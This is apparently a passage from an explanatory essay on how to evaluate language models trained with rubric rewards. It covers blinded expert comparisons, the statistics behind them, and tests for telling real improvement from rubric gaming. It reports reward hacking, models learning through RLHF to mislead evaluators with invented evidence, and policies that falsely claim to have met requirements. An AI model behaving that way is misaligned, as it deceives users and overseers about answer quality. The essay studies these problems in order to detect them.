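The order of the answers mustn't reveal which model wrote them. If the trained policy's answer always comes second, any tendency among the experts to favour the second answer will look like an improvement in the policy. Randomising the order for each pair, or showing each pair to two experts in opposite orders, prevents this.

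### A workable procedure

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Choose the checkpoint and the method of analysis first | Stops the researchers from picking whichever result looks best |
| Have the original and trained policies answer prompts that neither training nor checkpoint selection used | Measures what training changed, on new questions |
| Let experts choose either answer or a tie | Avoids forcing a preference where there is none |
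| Have other experts list the false claims in each answer, using reference works | Finds errors that a pleasant answer may conceal |
| Record the length of both answers | Shows whether longer answers explain the result |

The separate error count matters because a preference combines all of an answer's strengths and weaknesses into one choice. The trained policy might win 60 of 100 comparisons on childhood fever and still give a wrong dose in 12 answers, compared with 4 for the original. A developer should not release that policy, even if experts like its other answers very much.

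Answer length may also affect the result. Suppose the trained policy's answer is longer in 80 of the 100 pairs and wins 52 of them (65 per cent), but wins only 8 of the other 20 (40 per cent). Length may then account for much of the overall 60 per cent win rate. Simply subtracting that effect would be a mistake, though, because longer answers may contain information that a parent needs. A length limit during training makes the comparison easier to interpret.

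### How many comparisons are enough?

If experts prefer the trained policy in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the usual 95 per cent interval is

$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}}\approx0.60\pm0.096$$

or about 50 to 70 per cent. An exact calculation puts the lower end at 49.7, so the result is barely compatible with no preference at all. The table shows how the interval narrows when the observed preference stays at 60 per cent.

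| Independent comparisons | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 42–78% |
| 100 | 50–70% |
| 200 | 53–67% |
| 300 | 54–66% |
| 800 | 57–63% |

Three experts who judge the same pair may not provide three independent comparisons, because they are reacting to the same two answers. If their votes have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for judges implies that 300 votes on 100 pairs are equivalent to 150 independent votes.

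Treating different models' votes on the same pair as independent can change the conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of their test, with votes from ten models on each pair. The result was statistically significant 79 per cent of the time when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but only 52 per cent of the time when they treated each pair as one observation.

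Ties also reduce the evidence. With 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses, the trained policy wins 60 per cent of the untied comparisons, but the interval now runs from 49 to 71 per cent. Counting each tie as half a win gives 57.5 per cent. A report should print all three counts so that readers can see how much the result depends on the way ties are counted.

### The co-scientist study

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to write research plans. To get rubrics without expert authors, they had Llama-4-Maverick read published papers and extract up to three research goals from each, with 15 criteria and a reference plan for every goal. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut each rubric to ten criteria and selected the best goal from each paper. One goal was to design an automated system that improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Its criteria included working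 with many tools and determining when to stop revising the instructions.

A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans during training, using a rubric and a reference plan that the policy never saw. For each criterion, the grader looked for violations of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or needless cost, and gave credit only if it found none. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or had the wrong format. The researchers added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

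The frozen grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger grader. Later plans included more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the frozen grader's scores. The frozen grader also rated later plans as more cost-efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less so. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100.

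For the human study, 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans for 100 research goals from papers outside the training set. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. The instructions labelled the plans A and B, and experts saw the rubric only after comparing them. They could mark a quality as neutral, but only sparingly. Goel and colleagues don't report whether they randomised the order of the plans.

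| Quality | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The overall figure is a share of individual expert judgments, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of research goals. Its margin of error is 5.3 points. If only the 100 goals counted as independent, the margin would be about 9 points, and the experts' preference for the trained model would still be clear.

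The experts were unanimous on 33 goals, and the trained model won 31 of those. If every expert had voted independently with a 70 per cent chance of choosing the trained model, about 37 goals would have had unanimous votes. Experts judging the same two plans therefore agreed no more often than independent voting would predict, so the wider margin is probably too cautious, although tied scores may have lowered the number of unanimous votes. However, each expert judged an average of about 12 pairs, so one person's preference for thorough plans could influence many votes.

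This is good evidence that rubric training can produce answers people find more useful. The length limit makes padding an unlikely explanation, though the trained plans could have been longer within it. The low rating for feasibility supports Claude-4-Sonnet's finding on cost. Some of the unwanted complexity was evidently present by step 100, even though that checkpoint was chosen to avoid over-optimisation. No experts judged the later checkpoints, so the study doesn't show how much worse the plans became.

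Blinded comparison also shows that a model's choices can predict experts' choices poorly. When the models compared the plans directly, Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the expert majority only 50 per cent of the time, and GPT-5-Thinking 75.3 per cent. Yet Claude-4-Sonnet's rubric scores had helped select a checkpoint that the experts liked.

The same model's assessments of medical research plans conflicted. The rubric scores it gave rose from 38.8 to 43.5 per cent after medical training, but it chose the trained model's plans in only 28.5 per cent of direct comparisons. GPT-5-Thinking chose them in 60.7 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 69.1 per cent. Goel and colleagues had no medical experts to settle the disagreement.

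The experts preferred the trained plans, but in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, models comparing answers without the rubric usually chose the original policy's answers. Both results can be right, since the tasks and judges differed. Goel and colleagues also limited length, checked every criterion for flaws and vagueness, and stopped training early, and any of these could have reduced gaming.

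### What later expert comparisons add

A limited literature search found few expert comparisons, and none from 2026 that contradicts Goel and colleagues' result. The abstract of the conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6 per cent of goals. If that figure comes from 100 independent comparisons, a true even split is hard to rule out.

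*DEEPRUBRIC* includes a blinded comparison of 30 pairs of research reports, with three evaluators per pair and an option for ties. The evaluators preferred its 8-billion-parameter model to DR Tulu-8B, another research agent, on all three qualities they judged. The comparison didn't include the model as it was before training, so it can't show what rubric training changed. Thirty pairs would also leave a wide margin of error.

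### When experts approve wrong answers

Experts often disagree about the same answer. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites ER-Reason, a study in which physicians gave the same score for a final diagnosis only 52.6 per cent of the time. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes many borderline answers as broadly plausible but not explicit about matters such as when a case becomes an emergency. An expert may fill in what such an answer leaves out, as a model grader does.

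More worryingly, training may make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models trained to answer questions about long passages or write programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a policy against a learned reward model. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

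| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly improved. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Hiding the models' identities did not protect evaluators, because the outputs themselves were persuasive.

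Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training would cause this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. A policy trained under these conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

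In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran one setting, the questions with a general reward model, using a newer policy, full passages and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, however, so the cut passages can't explain the whole difference.

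Chandna and colleagues object to the training set-up, but they accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people. They didn't repeat the human study, and their objection doesn't undermine its finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models.

Researchers comparing rubric-trained policies should measure how well their experts detect errors. They could insert known errors, such as a wrong paracetamol dose, into 20 answers from each policy. If experts catch 15 in the original policy's answers but only 8 in the trained policy's, the trained policy's writing style probably makes errors harder to notice, and its wins in the main comparison are less trustworthy.

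## Where does satisfying a rubric end and gaming it begin?

Training on a rubric is meant to make answers satisfy it, so neither a higher score nor attention to the criteria is evidence of gaming. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, lists the usual reasons for giving university students the grading criteria in advance, and the first is that students can then shape their work more intelligently. A student who adds evidence because the criteria reward it has done what the teacher wanted. Gaming begins when credit no longer reflects quality, but none of the obvious tests can identify that point in every case. Their results differ most for text that is true and harmless but not very useful.

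### Four tests and their exceptions

One test for gaming is to show the rubric's author how an answer earned credit and ask whether they would withdraw it. This works well when an answer got credit for only coming close to what a criterion required. Someone who wrote a criterion about emergency help for a dangerous rash would not knowingly give credit for "Rashes are common with viral fevers." But the test fails if the author asked for the wrong thing. An author who required a section titled "Upper Age Limit" has no reason to withdraw credit for including one, even if the user didn't need it. The test may also be impossible to apply if a language model wrote the rubric, because there may be no author to ask.

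Rubric authors can be too quick to take credit away. Sadler reports that when a work's total score conflicts with their overall impression of it, teachers commonly adjust the scores on individual criteria until the two agree. A rubric author who did this would take credit away from any disappointing answer, whether or not it gamed the rubric.

Another test for gaming is whether the gain disappears under a second, equally good rubric. This test misses padding, because extra facts earn credit under almost any rubric, and it can mistake real improvement for gaming. Published lists of criteria for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 items, according to Sadler, but one collection built from such lists had more than 50. Suppose there are 50 reasonable criteria and two teachers each choose ten at random. On average, their lists share two criteria, so a student who masters everything on the first list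 may improve on only two items of the second. Teachers don't choose at random, so real lists probably overlap more, but a gain that shrinks under a second rubric may still be a real gain in something that rubric doesn't cover.

A developer could instead ask whether the user is better off. This is closest to what matters, but it depends partly on luck. A parent whose toddler turns out to have a cold gains nothing from a warning about meningitis, but the response was still right to include it. Conversely, a stock line about seeing a doctor might send one parent in a thousand to hospital in time. Averaging the benefit over many users removes the luck, but then almost any harmless addition has some small benefit.

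The last test is whether the behaviour appears only when the policy expects grading. A model that makes false claims only when it believes a grader is reading is clearly responding to the grader. But a small policy that has learned to add disclaimers will add them whether or not it expects grading, so this test would miss it. The test could also flag good behaviour, such as a coding agent writing a fuller report when it knows someone will review its work.

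### Five cases

The table applies the first three tests to five hypothetical additions to an answer, each of which raises the score. "Yes" means the addition counts as gaming under that test.

| Addition | Example | Author would withdraw the credit | Gain disappears under another good rubric | User is no better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful warning | "If she is hard to wake, call an ambulance," for a toddler with a fever | No | No | No |
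| Boilerplate warning | "See a doctor if you are concerned," even after advice on storing paracetamol | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Unneeded section | Causes of fever, for a parent who asked only for a dose | No, if the rubric asks for causes | Probably | Yes |
| Accurate summary | "This note covers the dose, the warning signs and the emergency number," and it does | No | No | Depends on the reader |
| False summary | The same sentence, but the note has no emergency number | Yes | No | Yes |

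The useful warning is the only case on which all three tests agree. The false summary is the clearest case of gaming, but it still passes when the rubric changes because it can fool a grader under any rubric that asks for an emergency number. The table leaves out the test about expecting grading because a single answer can't settle it. A policy that wrote all five additions out of habit would pass that test every time, even though it included the false summary.

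The disagreement over the unneeded section partly reflects a difference between students and language models. Sadler's *Grade integrity and the representation of academic achievement* defines grade integrity as the extent to which a grade is "strictly commensurate with the quality, breadth and depth" of a student's performance. Breadth deserves credit in a student's essay because the essay is partly a way to show what the student knows, whereas a parent who asks a language model for a dose only wants to know the dose. A rubric that rewards broad coverage treats the model's answer partly as if it were a student's exam answer.

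Testing a pattern across many answers may be more useful than judging a single answer. A developer could delete any feature that training has made more common and regrade the answers, as in the test for self-certification. Experts would then compare the two versions without seeing the rubric. If the score falls but the experts don't think the answers are worse, the feature was raising the score without improving the answers.

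By this standard, the useful warning is legitimate because experts would find the answer worse without it, and the false summary is gaming because they would find the answer better without it. The accurate summary could count as either, which seems right. But the test can't detect harmful omissions, because there is nothing to delete. It can also miss problems caused by a combination of features. For example, each of ten short sections may seem worth keeping when judged alone, even if together they make the advice to call an ambulance hard to find.

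### Why no list of criteria is complete

Sadler makes a broader version of this point about university work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. He compares two ways of grading it. In analytic grading, the assessor judges each preset criterion separately and usually combines the results with a formula. In holistic grading, the assessor judges the work as a whole and then uses criteria to explain the judgment. Most rubric-graded rewards are a form of analytic grading, with a language model as the assessor.

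Sadler argues that the two methods would give many works different grades even if assessors never made a mistake. A work that seems brilliant overall may not be outstanding on every criterion, and one that does well on every criterion may be mediocre overall. Sometimes the assessor can name the criterion missing from the list. In other cases, the missing quality may be something people learn to recognise through experience but can't put into words.

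Sadler also objects to adding up the scores, because good presentation can then earn credit for work that barely addresses the task. The value of one quality can also depend on another. A confident tone helps a parent if the dose is right and makes things worse if it is wrong, but separate scores for tone and accuracy can't reflect that. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, any of which might matter.

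In Sadler's view, the more finely a rubric divides quality, the harder it becomes to put the parts back together, because the relationships between them are lost. This suggests that developers who add a criterion after each exploit can remove that exploit without ever making the rubric complete.

Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. Reinforcement learning is, in effect, a long search for work that scores well without being good, since it rewards high scores however the policy gets them. A rubric can also give outstanding work a low score. If a toddler can't be woken, "Call an ambulance now" may be the best possible answer, but a rubric with 26 criteria would give it very few points.

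Sadler's argument is mainly conceptual. He developed his observations in conversations with academics and doesn't measure how often the two kinds of grading disagree. He also acknowledges that holistic judgments suffer from fatigue, bias, and the influence of the last work the assessor read. A grader's overall impression is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a policy has gamed its rubric.

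He also excludes some technical tasks whose criteria fully define quality. For example, a solution to some engineering problems might only need to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. A policy can't exploit omissions when the rubric is complete, but it could still exploit grading errors.

### How PReMISE identifies an exploit

PReMISE, the framework by Roy and colleagues, turns the boundary into a yes-or-no verdict. Unlike the rubrics in most of the training experiments, its criteria apply to many different prompts, and its judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10. The attacking model sees the criterion and a good reference answer. Its attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 and a third model, the verifier, calls the answer exploiting rather than genuine. The share of successful attacks is the Verified Fool Rate:

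$$\text{VFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\,v_i$$

There are *N* = 500 attacks per criterion. For attack *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the judge's score is at least 7, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the verifier labels the answer as exploiting. Both are otherwise 0. A criterion with 232 successful attacks would have a rate of 46.4 per cent, the average for PReMISE's criteria before any repairs.

Across six methods of producing criteria, the average attack success rate ranged from 29.7 to 51.7 per cent. Agreement between judges did not predict this rate. On one dataset, two sets of criteria had nearly the same agreement (0.805 and 0.811, where 1 is perfect), but attacks succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time against the first and 29.5 per cent against the second.

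Roy and colleagues argue that precise criteria are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a clear target. Their results support this only partly. PReMISE's precise criteria had a higher exploitation rate than a set of four broad ones, such as helpfulness and clarity, which averaged 33.0 per cent. But another method with few, broad criteria, such as "provides clear context", had the highest rate, 51.7 per cent. Many of the repairs that lowered PReMISE's rate also worked by making criteria more specific. The most aggressive repairs lowered it to 29.9 per cent, but agreement between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.488.

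### Which warning signs would condemn an honest answer?

These rates depend on the verifier's definition of gaming. It must label an answer as exploiting if it finds any of the nine warning signs listed in its instructions. The table pairs each sign with an invented example of an honest answer that might trigger it.

| Warning sign | Honest answer that might trigger it |
|---|---|
| Invented sources or statistics | Fictional footnotes that a novelist asked for |
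| Text revealing instructions to game a rubric | An explanation of how rubric gaming works, with a sample attack |
| Jargon out of proportion to the question | Clinical terms in reply to a nurse's casual question |
| Formal documents for simple questions | A one-page fever plan for a nervous babysitter |
| Elaborate formatting around thin content | A dosing table with only three rows |
| Exaggerated enthusiasm | A birthday message for a five-year-old |
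| Complex solutions to trivial problems | Backup steps in a short script that edits patient records |
| An invented persona or anecdote | A role-play that the user requested |
| Vagueness throughout | A cautious reply to a question that the evidence can't settle |

The verifier also has a list of signs that an answer is genuine, including a sincere attempt at the task and a length that suits the question, so it might accept many of these examples. To check its judgment, Roy and colleagues had three people label 42 high-scoring answers, 25 from attacks and 17 from ordinary use. By majority vote, 19 were exploiting and 23 were genuine. Six of the attacks had accidentally produced good answers.

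The verifier flagged 16 of the 19 exploits but also wrongly flagged 6 of the 23 genuine answers, or 26 per cent. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 46 per cent. Roy and colleagues describe most of the six as technically correct but stylistically suspicious. If a developer used such a verifier to penalise gaming during training, the policy might learn to write answers that look less suspicious but are no better.

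The verifier's printed prompt may encourage suspicion, because it states that the answer scored 7 or more and asks whether the answer earned that score or gamed the rubric. The paper nevertheless describes the verifier as blind to the judge's score.

The list also works poorly on the two summaries in the earlier table. One warning sign is an executive summary for a simple question, so the accurate summary could count against the babysitter's note. The false summary could be penalized for the same reason, but none of the nine signs covers a false claim that an answer is complete, so the verifier would have to detect the missing number without help from the list.

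Under another instruction, a high score for a mediocre answer is not the same as gaming. By that standard, most of the near misses that Mahmoud and colleagues collected would probably count as genuine. An answer that gives a paracetamol dose but not the time between doses is a reasonable attempt that the grader scored too generously. That seems fair for a single answer. But if training makes such incomplete answers more common because they get full credit, the policy is gaming its grader, even though no single answer looks suspicious. PReMISE judges answers one at a time, and its attacks come from a model told to cheat, so its results provide little evidence about this gradual kind of gaming.

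### Should the rubric change, or the policy?

One view is that the rubric is at fault. Sadler describes a published list of criteria as an implicit contract with students that nothing else will affect their grade. A teacher who notices a decisive new criterion while marking can't use it without breaking that contract. By analogy, a model that earns points within the rules has done nothing wrong, and the developer should fix the rules.

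This view is most convincing when the rubric explicitly rewards the unwanted behaviour. PReMISE derived a criterion from 1,000 pairs of answers with human preferences that rewards a final sentence that "explicitly indicates the task has been fully addressed". A policy that ends every answer with "This response meets all your requirements" meets that criterion. People may not have preferred such endings, because the method initially selects criteria that often distinguish the two answers in a pair, regardless of which one people chose.

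The analogy with a contract is limited. Students deserve fair notice because grades affect their careers, whereas the policies in these experiments usually are not shown their rubrics. The better reason to fix the rubric is that a policy will tend to relearn any habit that still earns points.

The opposing view is that the behaviour is itself a defect. If no rubric can be complete, a policy that always finds the easiest way to score will write poor answers under every rubric, and its developers will never finish repairing the rubrics. A babysitter who relies on the false summary will lack the emergency number, whoever is to blame. Developers can discourage some habits directly by adding the same criterion to every rubric, as several projects that encountered self-certification did.

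But a criterion against gaming can itself be gamed or misapplied, as the verifier's six false alarms suggest. It may also remove only the visible sign of gaming. In AdvancedIF's examples, the policy stopped claiming to have followed an instruction but still broke it.

The two views suit different cases. A false claim is a defect under any rubric, so it makes sense to train the policy not to make one. If the text is true and the rubric required it, as with the unneeded section on causes, the developer should change the rubric. Adding a penalty while leaving the original reward in place would only make the two criteria conflict.

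Rewriting the criterion may be enough to stop it from rewarding boilerplate warnings. The criterion "advises seeing a doctor" rewards the stock line, but "names the symptoms that mean this child should see a doctor today" rewards only a warning that a parent can act on.
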